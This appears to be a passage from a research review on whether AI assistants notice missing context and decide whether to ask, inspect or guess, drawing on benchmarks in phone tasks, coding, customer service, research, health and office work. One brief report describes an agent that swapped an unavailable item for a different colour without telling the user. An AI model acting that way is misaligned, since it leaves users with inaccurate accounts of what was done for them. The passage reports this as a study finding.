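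A fuller test would include ordinary people as well as designers. Each person might spend 20 minutes describing their taste, with an assistant asking questions and showing examples, and another 20 minutes comparing about 130 pairs. Half would start with the description and half with the comparisons, because doing one may help with the other. The same model would then predict their choices on new pages from the description, from the comparisons, from both, and from neither, to measure how well a plain default does.

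Participants would also need to repeat some choices a week later, and to score some pages individually instead of comparing them. If descriptions predicted the new choices as well as comparisons did, an assistant could learn most taste by asking. If comparisons predicted clearly better and people repeated their choices, their taste would be stable but hard to put into words, and an assistant should collect choices and remember them. If people were consistent within each method but preferred different pages when scoring than when comparing, that would suggest constructed preferences, and an assistant would do better to show variants of each new page than to rely on a profile.

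## Whether assistants can tell what is missing and where to find it

An assistant can choose a suitable way to fill a gap only if it notices the gap and judges correctly who or what has the answer. These abilities can fail separately. One agent redoing the sign-up page may assume that the company wants more sign-ups, without considering what the page is for. Another may notice that the goal is unclear but look for it in last year's plan, which was written before the meeting about fake accounts.

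An agent can guess correctly, so a successful result doesn't prove that it noticed something was missing from the request. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests web agents that also receive images from the user's point of view, and it reviews 78 successful attempts at tasks with unclear requests. In 69 of them, the agent picked an item while at least two readings of the request still called for different choices.

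### Phone tasks with two sources of answers

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 130 tasks in which every missing detail has one known source. The tasks take place on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps, which belongs to a fictional person called Jordan Avery. The agent starts with a log of 3,051 past events, such as bank transfers, messages and restaurant bookings, and can also question a language model that plays Jordan. Each missing detail either can be established from the log or is known only to Jordan.

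Suppose Jordan tells an assistant, "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", without giving the restaurant's name, the time or the number of people. The log shows where Jordan usually eats, so asking about that would waste Jordan's time. But the log can't show what time Jordan wants to eat tomorrow or how many people are coming, so the assistant has to ask.

The researchers scored whether the agent carried out the required actions, such as booking a table at all, and whether each choice matched what Jordan wanted. They also scored the questions:

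recall = details only Jordan knew that the agent asked for ÷ all details only Jordan knew

precision = details only Jordan knew that the agent asked for ÷ all the agent's requests for information

An agent that asked about the restaurant and the number of people, but not the time, would have a recall and a precision of one half each. Repeated requests also lower precision.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Actions completed | Right on details in the log | Right on details only Jordan knew | Recall | Precision |
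|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
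| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

Agents scored lower on whole tasks than on single actions partly because a task had about five criteria on average, and an agent that met each one 90% of the time would meet all five only 59% of the time. The gap between the two kinds of detail is more informative. Every agent did worse on details that only Jordan knew, and even Claude Opus 5 asked for less than half of them. The agents had permission to ask, since their instructions told them to do so when a detail mattered and they couldn't settle it confidently.

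Kimi K3 asked for 15.9% of the details only Jordan knew but got about 39% of them right, so some of its guesses were correct even though the researchers had tried to choose values that differed from the apps' defaults.

### Gaps that agents overlooked or misjudged

Ning and colleagues then read the failed attempts of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B and sorted the wrong choices into four types.

| Source of the answer | The agent never saw a decision to make | The agent saw the decision and got it wrong |
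|---|---|---|
| Jordan | It booked flights on the dates the app had already filled in | It booked a car for at most four when Jordan was one of five friends |
| The log | It booked a Japanese restaurant without the bar seat Jordan usually chooses there | It recorded a run as Jordan's "usual morning workout", though Jordan had switched to cycling |

At least one of these errors appeared in 89% of Sonnet's failed attempts and 84% of Qwen's. In the errors in the middle column, the agent failed to notice that information was missing. In the car booking, it failed to locate the answer because it treated the group's size as something it could work out. In the cycling example, it went to the right source but misread it. Qwen often mentioned asking Jordan in its written reasoning before it settled on a guess.

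Other agents have gone ahead even after stating that something was missing. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) gave agents a long chain of sums in which they eventually could no longer see earlier results. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it no longer had a number it needed, then continued without recovering it. A GPT-5.6 model gave a wrong answer without mentioning any problem.

### Asking before starting

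Agents in *iPrefBench* noticed far more gaps when they were instructed to compare the request with the log before starting a task, list what they couldn't settle from the log, and ask Jordan about it. Sonnet's recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0%, and its task completion rate from 39.2% to 53.8%. Qwen3.8-27B's recall rose from 21.2% to 69.0%, and its completion rate from 26.2% to 35.4%. Both models could evidently recognise many more gaps than they had acted on without the instruction.

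They were worse at leaving out unnecessary questions. Sonnet's precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%, and Qwen's from 70.6% to 60.9%. Sonnet's percentages imply that its requests rose from 48 to 226, while those that produced something only Jordan knew rose from 29 to 96, so only about 38% of the extra requests were useful. The 226 requests still average fewer than two per task, which many people might accept for a better result. Some of the "unnecessary" requests may have been sensible, since the scoring gives no credit for confirming a choice that can be guessed from the log but not established.

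With no log, Qwen got about 35% of the recorded details right. Giving it the 50 most relevant events raised this to about 63%, and the full log added nothing more. But Qwen's recall fell from 33.6% with no log to 21.2% with the full log. The log prevented some needless questions, but agents with more of it also asked for less of the information the log couldn't contain. An assistant with wide access to someone's records may therefore need stronger prompting to ask about the current occasion.

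In two small groups of tasks, past behavior was a poor guide to what the user wanted. In 11 tasks, the request overrode a habit, as when someone who always takes the cheapest car asks for a premium one. In another 10, a habit had recently changed, for example from window seats to aisle seats. In both groups, the agents matched Jordan's wishes less often than in the test as a whole, but they completed the actions about as well as usual.

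In 13 further tasks where the usual choice was unavailable, the agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual, and every agent was right about more of the details that only Jordan knew. An agent can easily notice an empty search result, but nothing on the screen shows that a habit is out of date. Even so, one agent ordered a pink tumbler because the usual cream one was unavailable, and didn't mention the change. Another searched for an unavailable steak until it ran out of steps.

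*iPrefBench* makes the source of a missing detail easier to find than it would be in ordinary life. Reviewers rewrote the log wherever the evidence for a habit was weak, and no detail had two possible sources. All the tasks concern one invented person, who answers promptly and accurately. Real records would contain more half-formed habits, and it would often be less clear whether to guess or ask.

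### Knowing that something is missing and knowing what

An assistant may know that it lacks something without knowing what. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, by Huang and colleagues, tests these two abilities separately with 5,251 problems from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In the logic problems, a model receives a few facts about a person called Alice and rules such as "if Alice is plain and proud, she is smart", and has to work out whether she is smart. The researchers know how many more facts are needed to guarantee an answer, and which ones.

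In one test, 17 models estimated how many facts were missing from each problem. On average, they called only 0.6% of the incomplete problems complete. But the prompt explicitly asked whether the question could be answered, and a model that always reported a gap would have made no such errors. The models were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5% of problems with one missing fact, 50% of those with two and 25.5% of those with three. When two facts were missing, the models underestimated the number over four times as often as they overestimated it.

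Choosing the right facts was even harder. GPT-5 picked the right fact only 58.5% of the time when told that it needed exactly one. When models could choose any number of facts, none found the exact set in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts or 20% of those with three.

The models then asked about one fact at a time until they were ready to answer. Asking more questions made up for choosing them poorly. Gemini 3 Flash was better than GPT-5 at picking a single missing fact, with 78% right. But when three facts were missing, it stopped after an average of 2.8 questions and had enough information in only 40.5% of tasks, while GPT-5 asked 4.7 questions and had enough in 95.5%. In 81.5% of tasks, GPT-5 also kept asking after it had enough information. The test didn't penalize this, but it would annoy a person. The prompt had told the models that they didn't have enough facts, so these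 results don't show whether they would have noticed by themselves.

The models' written reasoning also suggests that a vague awareness of a gap is of little use. Whether a model said it needed more information did not predict whether it would gather enough. A better predictor was the share of the facts it considered asking about that it needed. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised the odds of success by about 70%.

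In many of these failures, the model still gave the right final answer. When problems lacked three facts, Gemini 3 Flash answered 67.5% correctly but had enough information for only 40.5%. In a medical test, a mid-sized Qwen model chose the right answer 58% to 69% of the time from the patient's opening information alone, compared with 86% to 91% from the full case. An evaluation that counts only right answers would therefore overstate how well models recognise missing information. Huang and colleagues also did not test whether models can tell where to find an answer, because a single source answered every question.

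### When every attempt makes the same assumption

Developers can look for missing context by comparing a model's attempts at the same request, rather than relying on the model to recognise the gap directly. For a programming request, the system has the model write the program several times, runs every version on the same inputs and groups the versions that give the same outputs. If there is more than one group, the request probably allows more than one reading, and the system asks the user about the difference.

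Comparing several attempts at a task doesn't reveal missing context when every attempt makes the same wrong assumption. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) calls this "detrimental semantic collapse". In one example, the task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned the largest number of any type, but the person who wrote the task wanted the largest whole number. Because all the versions agreed, comparing them would not have prompted a question.

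Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on three sets of Python tasks, in their original form and in versions that other researchers had deliberately made unclear. Unclear descriptions made the programs 2.79 times as inconsistent on average. But 50% to 73% of the unclear descriptions in MBPP, a set of 378 simple tasks, still produced ten matching programs. All ten were wrong in 23% to 55% of tasks, compared with 10% to 16% for the original descriptions.

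The researchers then let GPT-4.1-mini ask questions whenever its programs disagreed, with another model answering from the original task.

| Tasks | Wrong, with no question asked | Solved without questions | Solved with questions | Solved from the original description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 23.0% | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.3% | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 49.7% | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% |
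| HumanEval, unclear | 11.0% | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, unclear | 31.9% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% |

The alarm was useful but missed a lot. For the incomplete MBPP tasks, which come closest to requests with missing context, asking questions recovered less than half of the loss. The LiveCodeBench figure is poor evidence about missing context. Its tasks are hard competition problems, and making them unclear hardly changed how often the model was consistently wrong, so most of those errors were probably failures to solve the problem.

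*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) reports a misleading result from the same experiment, that one round of questions raises the rate of consistently wrong answers on MBPP to between 37% and 77%. Each conversation ended only when the programs agreed, so every answer that was still wrong at the end counted as consistently wrong. On the ambiguous tasks, the share of consistently wrong answers rose from 23.0% to 48.7%, but the total share of wrong answers fell from 63.6% to 48.7%.

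More attempts make the alarm more sensitive, though only slowly. Suppose *n* programs all agree. To be 95% confident that the next one has less than a probability ε of differing, the system needs

*n* = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − ε)

For ε = 1%, this is about 300 programs, which would cost over $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If only ten programs are generated and they all match, the model could still produce another reading about a quarter of the time. More attempts won't help if the model never produces the reading the user meant. PROUR has the same weakness.

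There may be other ways to detect ambiguity. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) also found that measures based on consistency miss ambiguous questions, and that asking some models to state how uncertain they are works better. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) argues that rewording a question tends to impose one interpretation on it. Its method, which perturbs the question without first interpreting it, detected ambiguity more reliably than comparing answers did.

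A third approach uses the model's internal activity. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) trained simple classifiers on this activity to recognise questions with missing information. An incomplete question scored higher than a complete one 77% to 97% of the time, depending on the pair of mathematics datasets used for training and testing. But in conversations, a system that used these scores to decide when to hold back from answering did not reliably beat ordinary answering. Even perfect labels of missing information would have added little, because the models made poor use of the clarifications they received.

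### Results from newer models

The semantic collapse study used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might consider more readings of a request. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web tasks. A language model rewrote each request in the words of different people, such as a retired person or a busy manager. The tested models met 69% of the requirements with the original requests and 44% with the rewritten ones. They asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of the questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

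Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't help. It met 43.4% of the requirements in rewritten requests without this rule and 42.1% with it. The simulated users sometimes replied with new constraints that the scoring didn't cover. Unstated requirements alone explained only 17.1% of the cases in which rewording lowered the score. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user had told it and still got something wrong. *iPrefBench* did report gains, but its instruction was to list every unsettled detail, which is more demanding than asking one question.

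Training can make agents better at deciding whether to ask. *CLEAT* trained an agent that asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask on 84% of vague and complete instructions combined. In the *AM-Bench* experiments, the choice of harness affected how often agents asked questions even more than the choice of model did. Research agents, like phone and coding agents, tend to go ahead without asking.

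### Whether the failures count against sorting gaps by kind

An assistant must notice that information is missing before it can choose a remedy by the kind of gap or estimate the value of asking. An agent that never considers the number of guests can do neither, so its failure is little evidence about whether the kind of gap should decide the remedy. The gains from adding a single instruction suggest that much of this weakness is specific to present models and the way developers use them.

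Failures to locate the answer are a more serious problem for the four kinds. Jordan's home address and the number of people coming to dinner tomorrow are both user facts, but the log contains only the address. Even a perfect model that knew only that it lacked "a user fact" could not tell whether to search the log or ask the user. In *iPrefBench*, the important distinction is between lasting facts and habits, which leave traces in the log, and details of the present occasion, which usually don't. Dividing user facts this way would make the rule more useful, though recent changes of habit would still cause mistakes.

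The kinds might be more useful as a checklist for noticing missing context. Before starting, an assistant could check whether it knows enough about the user, their taste, the environment and the goal. The instruction that helped in *iPrefBench* didn't list any categories, so it is unclear whether a checklist would work better.

Researchers could test why assistants fail to fill in missing context by giving them one more piece of information at a time. *iPrefBench* already labels every missing detail with its source, so the same tasks could be run with an agent that gets no help, one that gets a list of the missing details, one that gets the list and the kind of each detail, and one that gets the list and the source of each detail. If the list alone helped a lot, that would mean the main problem is noticing what is missing. If adding the kind helped little but adding the source helped a lot,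 even for the strongest models, that would count against dividing missing context into the four kinds. If the agent with no help caught up with the others as models improved, that would mean the failures came from the models' limitations. The tasks would also need to include some complete requests, and details that the agent can find only on the screen or in files, so that an agent couldn't score well by asking about everything.

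## Which kind of gap dominates in which domain

A kind of gap can dominate a domain because it comes up most often or because it does the most damage when left unfilled. A request to redo a sign-up page might raise thirty questions about the code and only one about the goal, but a wrong guess about the goal could make the whole page useless.

### Customer service

Li and colleagues, who built PROUR to choose between asking and inspecting, counted what agents were unsure about in τ-bench, a simulated test of customer service for a shop and an airline. They had GPT-5.5 label each step of past runs, then corrected its labels. Of the 19,022 steps where agents were uncertain, the answer was on the company's side in 89.1% and with the customer in 10.9%.

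| What the agent was unsure about | Steps | Who or what had the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which customer, order or booking was involved | 6,438 | Company |
| The current state of an order or booking | 3,880 | Company |
| Whether it had filled in a tool request correctly | 2,356 | Company |
| What the customer wanted | 2,075 | Customer |
| Whether a calculation was right | 1,751 | Company |
| Whether it had carried out its plan | 1,243 | Company |
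| Details it asked the customer for but could have looked up | 645 | Company |
| The company's rules | 596 | Company |
| Whether part of the request remained undone | 38 | Company |

Four of these categories are mainly checks on the agent's own work: the tool requests, the calculations and the two about unfinished work. In one case, the agent had calculated $255 when the company's system reported $305. Without those four categories, the customer's share rises to about 15%. Some cases in the largest category may also count toward the customer's share, because an agent can't look up a booking until it knows who is asking.

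The count also gives every gap equal weight. Suppose an assistant changing a flight lacks nine facts from the airline's system and doesn't know what the traveller means by "later". If each missing fact would do 1 unit of damage and misreading "later" would do 20, the environment accounts for 90% of the gaps but only 31% of the possible damage.

The tests of PROUR also suggest that how often a kind of gap occurs is a poor guide to how much filling it helps. The table shows success rates on τ³-bench, a later version of the test that includes a telecoms company.

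| Company | Agent alone | Asking only | Inspecting only | PROUR, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 17.3% | 26.3% | 25.4% | 29.8% |
| Airline | 20.0% | 28.0% | 28.0% | 30.0% |
| Telecoms | 13.7% | 20.2% | 25.4% | 27.2% |

If every gap mattered equally, inspecting should have helped about eight times as much as asking, but it helped more than asking only at the telecoms company. The comparison understates the value of inspecting, because the agent could query the company's systems even without PROUR, as in the original test. Still, a customer service agent that only looked things up would miss much of the benefit. It should find out what the customer wants before taking steps that depend on it, and look up nearly everything else.

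### Coding

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on real use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude sorted the reasons why Claude Code stopped and why users interrupted it, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) and 500,000 interruptions. The table lists only the common reasons, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

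| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
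| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The interruptions suggest that missing context about the environment is common, although the largest category also includes corrections of plain mistakes. The stops are more mixed. About a third were for test results, credentials or access, which are environment gaps that the agent couldn't fill itself. A choice between approaches could depend on any of the four kinds of missing context. Someone choosing between two ways to block fake accounts might be deciding how many real sign-ups the company is willing to lose, or might know that it is about to replace its e-mail system.

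Neither column includes the gaps that the agent filled by reading. An agent that finds the site's framework in the code has no reason to stop, so environment gaps are probably more common than these figures suggest. The figures also leave out wrong guesses that nobody noticed.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These shares are only indirect evidence about gaps, because a user who states the goal in the first message has made a planning decision without leaving anything out.

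A coding agent should therefore read the project first, then ask the user for any access or test results it can't get itself. It should let the user choose the approach when the choice affects what the result is for. A project's instruction file could supply some of the technical context that people now interrupt the agent to give.

### Research

Wen and colleagues analysed questions from three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science. For two weeks, these researchers asked a deep research agent called DR Tulu questions from their own work. The agent couldn't hold a conversation, so when a report fell short, they rewrote the question and submitted it as a new request.

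In 176 of 203 pairs of first and last questions, the last question added information. Of these 176 first questions, 45% lacked scope (such as a period, place or population), 37% lacked precise terminology and 33% lacked preferences about the answer. About a fifth lacked more than one of these. The sample covers only three people and leaves out questions that the agent answered well the first time, so it shows which gaps the agent failed to guess.

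Wen's team then removed the same kinds of information from complete questions in three benchmarks. DR Tulu, another research agent called Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools answered both versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer on how well it met the original need. The table shows the three agents' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Information removed | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
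|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Preferences | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Scope | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Terminology | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| All three | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Scope was the most common omission in the researchers' questions, but vague terminology lowered scores more than missing scope did on two of the three benchmarks. This comparison is only suggestive, because each row covers only the questions that contained that kind of information.

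One complete question was about using a mist of the drug tranexamic acid to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the operation was left out, DR Tulu's report shifted towards people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another question included the name of a species of fungus that traps worms. When the name was replaced with "a fungus", the report also covered unrelated mushrooms, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Some omissions did no harm. When the severity was left out of a question about how methotrexate treats moderate-to-severe eczema, the report still got full marks because it covered severe cases anyway.

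The agents seldom asked what the user meant. Even with all three kinds of information missing, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch asked in at most 2% of runs on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18%. Most runs showed no sign that the agent had noticed a gap. When agents noticed one, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead. In three of the four conditions, those answers lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the more serious gaps, which are harder to fill by guessing.

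They also conclude that the agents filled gaps from what they had learned in training. When a question lacked information, fewer of the agents' search words came from the question, and more had no visible source in the question, earlier searches or the documents found so far. This measure partly reflects the editing itself, because if the researchers delete "tonsillectomy" and the agent correctly guesses it, the word counts as having no visible source. The broader changes in searching are better evidence. With all three kinds of information missing, the agents switched between topics more often and narrowed their searches less. They also found more new documents without drawing on them more in later searches.

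Missing scope is usually a gap in the goal, so the agent should ask about it before a long search. Asking for a missing term may not work, because a junior researcher may not know the right one. The agent can instead look up candidate terms and ask which one fits, much as Taylor's librarians did a quick search before asking whether they were close.

### Health

The right answer to "What should I take for a headache?" can depend on facts about the person asking that the question doesn't hint at, such as their risk of bleeding. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) uses this example to show that a clear question can still lack a fact that changes the advice.

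Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario, decide what care they needed, and name the conditions that might be responsible. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later.

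Omitted facts explain only part of the poor results. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the whole scenario, but about 69% of the time in conversations with participants. The participants listed a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. More of the loss therefore came after a model had named a relevant condition than before. Participants had the full scenario in front of them, so patients describing their own symptoms may leave out more.

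Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model playing the participants. The simulated participants did better than the real ones, and their scores for naming conditions showed no relationship with the real participants' scores across scenarios. The experiment with people took place in 2024, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do.

More recent tests suggest that models still fail to ask about many important facts. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with simulated users. Its health score measures how much the assistant covered of what a consultation should ask about. The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 62%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6 Astra scored 59%. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), where models interviewed simulated patients, most models left out the patient's past medical history more often than anything else. Even the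 model with the lowest omission rate left it out about 62% of the time.

The missing fact may already be in an earlier conversation. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the answers twice, first without the user's history and then with a profile drawn from their earlier conversations. With the profile, the share of conversations rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations rated safe without the profile were rated unsafe with it. Advice to fast, for example, may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone who has mentioned an eating disorder.

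Some of that rise may have come from the judge being more cautious when given any list of health problems. The ratings are also a language model's estimates of risk, not measurements of harm to patients. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella add that the conversation history already contained the information needed to avoid most of the harms they documented. For the harms that only the profile revealed, this follows from the method, because the profile contained only information from that history. The study can't show how often the user had never mentioned the crucial fact.

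In health advice, the dominant gap is probably missing facts about the user. An assistant with access to someone's history should check it for relevant conditions and medicines, then ask about anything recent or missing before giving advice that could do harm. The advice also needs to be clear enough to use, since many people in Bean's study missed a correct suggestion.

### Office work

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues tested models on tasks that professionals from 44 occupations had based on their own work. In one experiment, they cut the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length. The shorter versions could leave out where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem or how to format the result. Experts rated GPT-5's work lower on these versions, and the researchers report that it particularly struggled to work out the context.

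This suggests that missing information about the environment matters in office work, but the experiment removed several kinds of information at once. The location of the data is part of the environment, while formatting could be a matter of taste or part of the goal. We can't tell from the result which omission did the most damage.

The original tasks aren't a good guide to how much people usually leave out either. Experts rated 89% of them as well specified, but each had gone through several rounds of review. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that discovering the full context of a task at work often takes effort. They also excluded tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge or on communication between people, which are probably the tasks with the most missing context.

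An agent may have access to the right records and still fail to find the answer. *Era by Eon* (2026) tested 12 agents on eight questions about knowledge hidden in one company's business data. The hardest questions required picking one record from several that looked alike, and on two such questions the agents answered correctly in only 1 of 84 runs. When several records still look plausible after a search, an office agent should show them to someone who knows the company instead of choosing one.

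### Visual design and writing

Professional designers often disagree about which of two screens is better when both were made for the same brief, which fixes the goal and most of the environment. This suggests that taste matters in visual design even when the other gaps are filled. It doesn't show that taste is the context people most often leave out, or that leaving it out does the most damage. For the sign-up page, a mistake about fake accounts would harm the company more than a dull colour scheme.

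Evidence about writing is even less direct. Expert graders in *GDPval* agreed 71% of the time when comparing pieces of office work, while pairs of designers in *DesignPref* agreed on 62% of screens. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the office work included spreadsheets and slides as well as prose, and the graders also judged accuracy. Still, the higher agreement on office work fits the idea that personal taste matters less in judging writing at work than in judging the look of a screen.

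In many writing requests, like the one for a Valentine's card, the main gap is probably missing facts or a missing goal rather than an unstated style preference. An apology to a customer, for example, depends on what went wrong and whether the company will offer a refund. An assistant can ask for these facts first, then use a draft to find out which tone the person likes. For visual design, it can draft sooner, as long as it knows what the page is for.

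### Differences within a domain

Alternatively, the type of task may matter more than the domain. Health provides some evidence. In the conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied, answers to questions about symptoms or the care of a condition were high-risk in 33% to 48% of cases, even before the judge saw the user's history, compared with 8% to 12% for general health information. Someone with chest pain needs to share personal details, but someone who asks how vaccines work may not, and questioning them about their medical history would waste their time.

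Results also vary within customer service. Inspecting alone lowered success by about one point in the shop tasks of the original τ-bench but raised it by about eight points in those of τ³-bench. The domain and type of company were the same, so something else about the tests must explain the difference.

The mix of tasks in a domain can also change quickly. According to Anthropic, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, while writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. If requests for bug fixes mostly lack technical details and requests for documents mostly lack a goal or facts, the most common gap in Claude Code requests could change within a year.

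People who make similar requests may also leave out different things. Claude Code sessions with users rated as novices met Anthropic's strictest test of success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. The comparison accounted for the kind and value of the work. This gap may be partly because experts supply more of the context that matters. But the ratings depended partly on how precisely users gave directions, so some of the link between expertise and complete requests comes from how expertise was measured.

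Another explanation is that what an assistant can access matters more than the domain. In *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, some unstated requirements apply only to the current session and others persist across sessions. An agent can infer a requirement from memory or ask a focused question about it, so it might have to ask about a preference in the first session but not in the third. Likewise, a coding agent has to stop and ask for access only if it lacks the necessary password or permissions.

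The software around a model, called a harness, affects the model's success as well as how often it asks questions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues found that switching from one harness to another raised a DeepSeek model's average success on incomplete tasks by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

What an assistant can access affects the best way to fill a gap, but not which information the request left out. Differences between tasks challenge the claim about domains more directly, because they can change which kind of gap dominates. The domain is still useful for a first guess, since a developer usually knows it before any request arrives. But once an assistant has read the request and knows what it can access, it should probably give those facts more weight.

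### A study of all four kinds

No published study seems to have measured all four kinds of gap across domains with one method. *PersonaChatBench* comes closest, with 806 tasks in health, coding, mathematics, finance, customer service and travel. It gives the same task to simulated users with different needs and preferences, but it doesn't compare how much each kind of gap (user facts, taste, environment and goals) hurts the results. Each domain also has its own measure of success, so a score of 60% in health and 95% in coding doesn't mean that health requests have more gaps.

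The models' rankings suggest that skill in one domain is a poor guide to skill in another. MiniMax M3 ranked first in health and last in customer service, while Gemini 3.8 ranked first in customer service and third from last in health. A developer therefore can't assume that a model good at looking things up for customers will also ask patients the right questions.

A better study would start with real requests. People could donate their conversations, as the ChatGPT users did, along with the files and records an assistant would need. Soon afterwards, each person would explain what they had wanted. Reviewers would then list the pieces of missing context that could change the right response, and label each by its kind and by who or what had the answer.

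To measure damage, the researchers would run an agent with the full context and again with one piece removed. The person who made the request would score both results without knowing which was which. The damage from a gap is the drop in the score, and for each domain

share of damage from a kind = total damage from gaps of that kind ÷ total damage from all gaps

Comparing this with each kind's share of the count would show whether the most common gaps are also the most harmful. The researchers would sometimes need to remove two pieces of context together, because an agent might be able to recover either one from the other. For instance, an agent could learn about the fake accounts from a ticket or from the user's e-mails.

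Researchers would repeat the runs with three levels of access: the request alone, the request plus past conversations, and both of those plus files and systems. They could then test whether domain, task type or level of access best predicts which gap does the most damage in new requests. If task type predicted this much better than domain, developers should set assistants' habits by task. If the most damaging gap changed mostly with access, a fixed rule for each domain would soon go out of date as assistants gained new permissions.

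If one kind of gap is the main one in about 40% of a domain's requests, the study would need about 370 requests from different people to estimate that share to within five percentage points. Covering seven domains would take about 2,600. Until someone does this study, the evidence supports only provisional answers about which kind dominates in each domain.

| Domain | Leading gap | Remedy to try first | Strength of evidence |
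|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Environment, by count | Inspect, but ask what the customer wants before acting on it | Moderate for the count, weak for the damage |
| Coding | Environment, then the goal | Inspect, then ask about choices that affect the goal | Moderate, from real use of one company's product |
| Research | Goal, especially scope | Ask about scope; look up terms and offer candidates | Good for the damage, weak for how common each gap is |
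| Health | User facts | Check the person's history, then ask | Good that missing facts matter, weak that they outrank other gaps |
| Office work | Probably environment | Inspect, and ask when several records fit | Weak |
| Visual design | Perhaps taste, once the goal is clear | Show drafts | Weak |
| Writing | Unclear, perhaps user facts or the goal | Ask for key facts and the purpose, then draft | Very weak |
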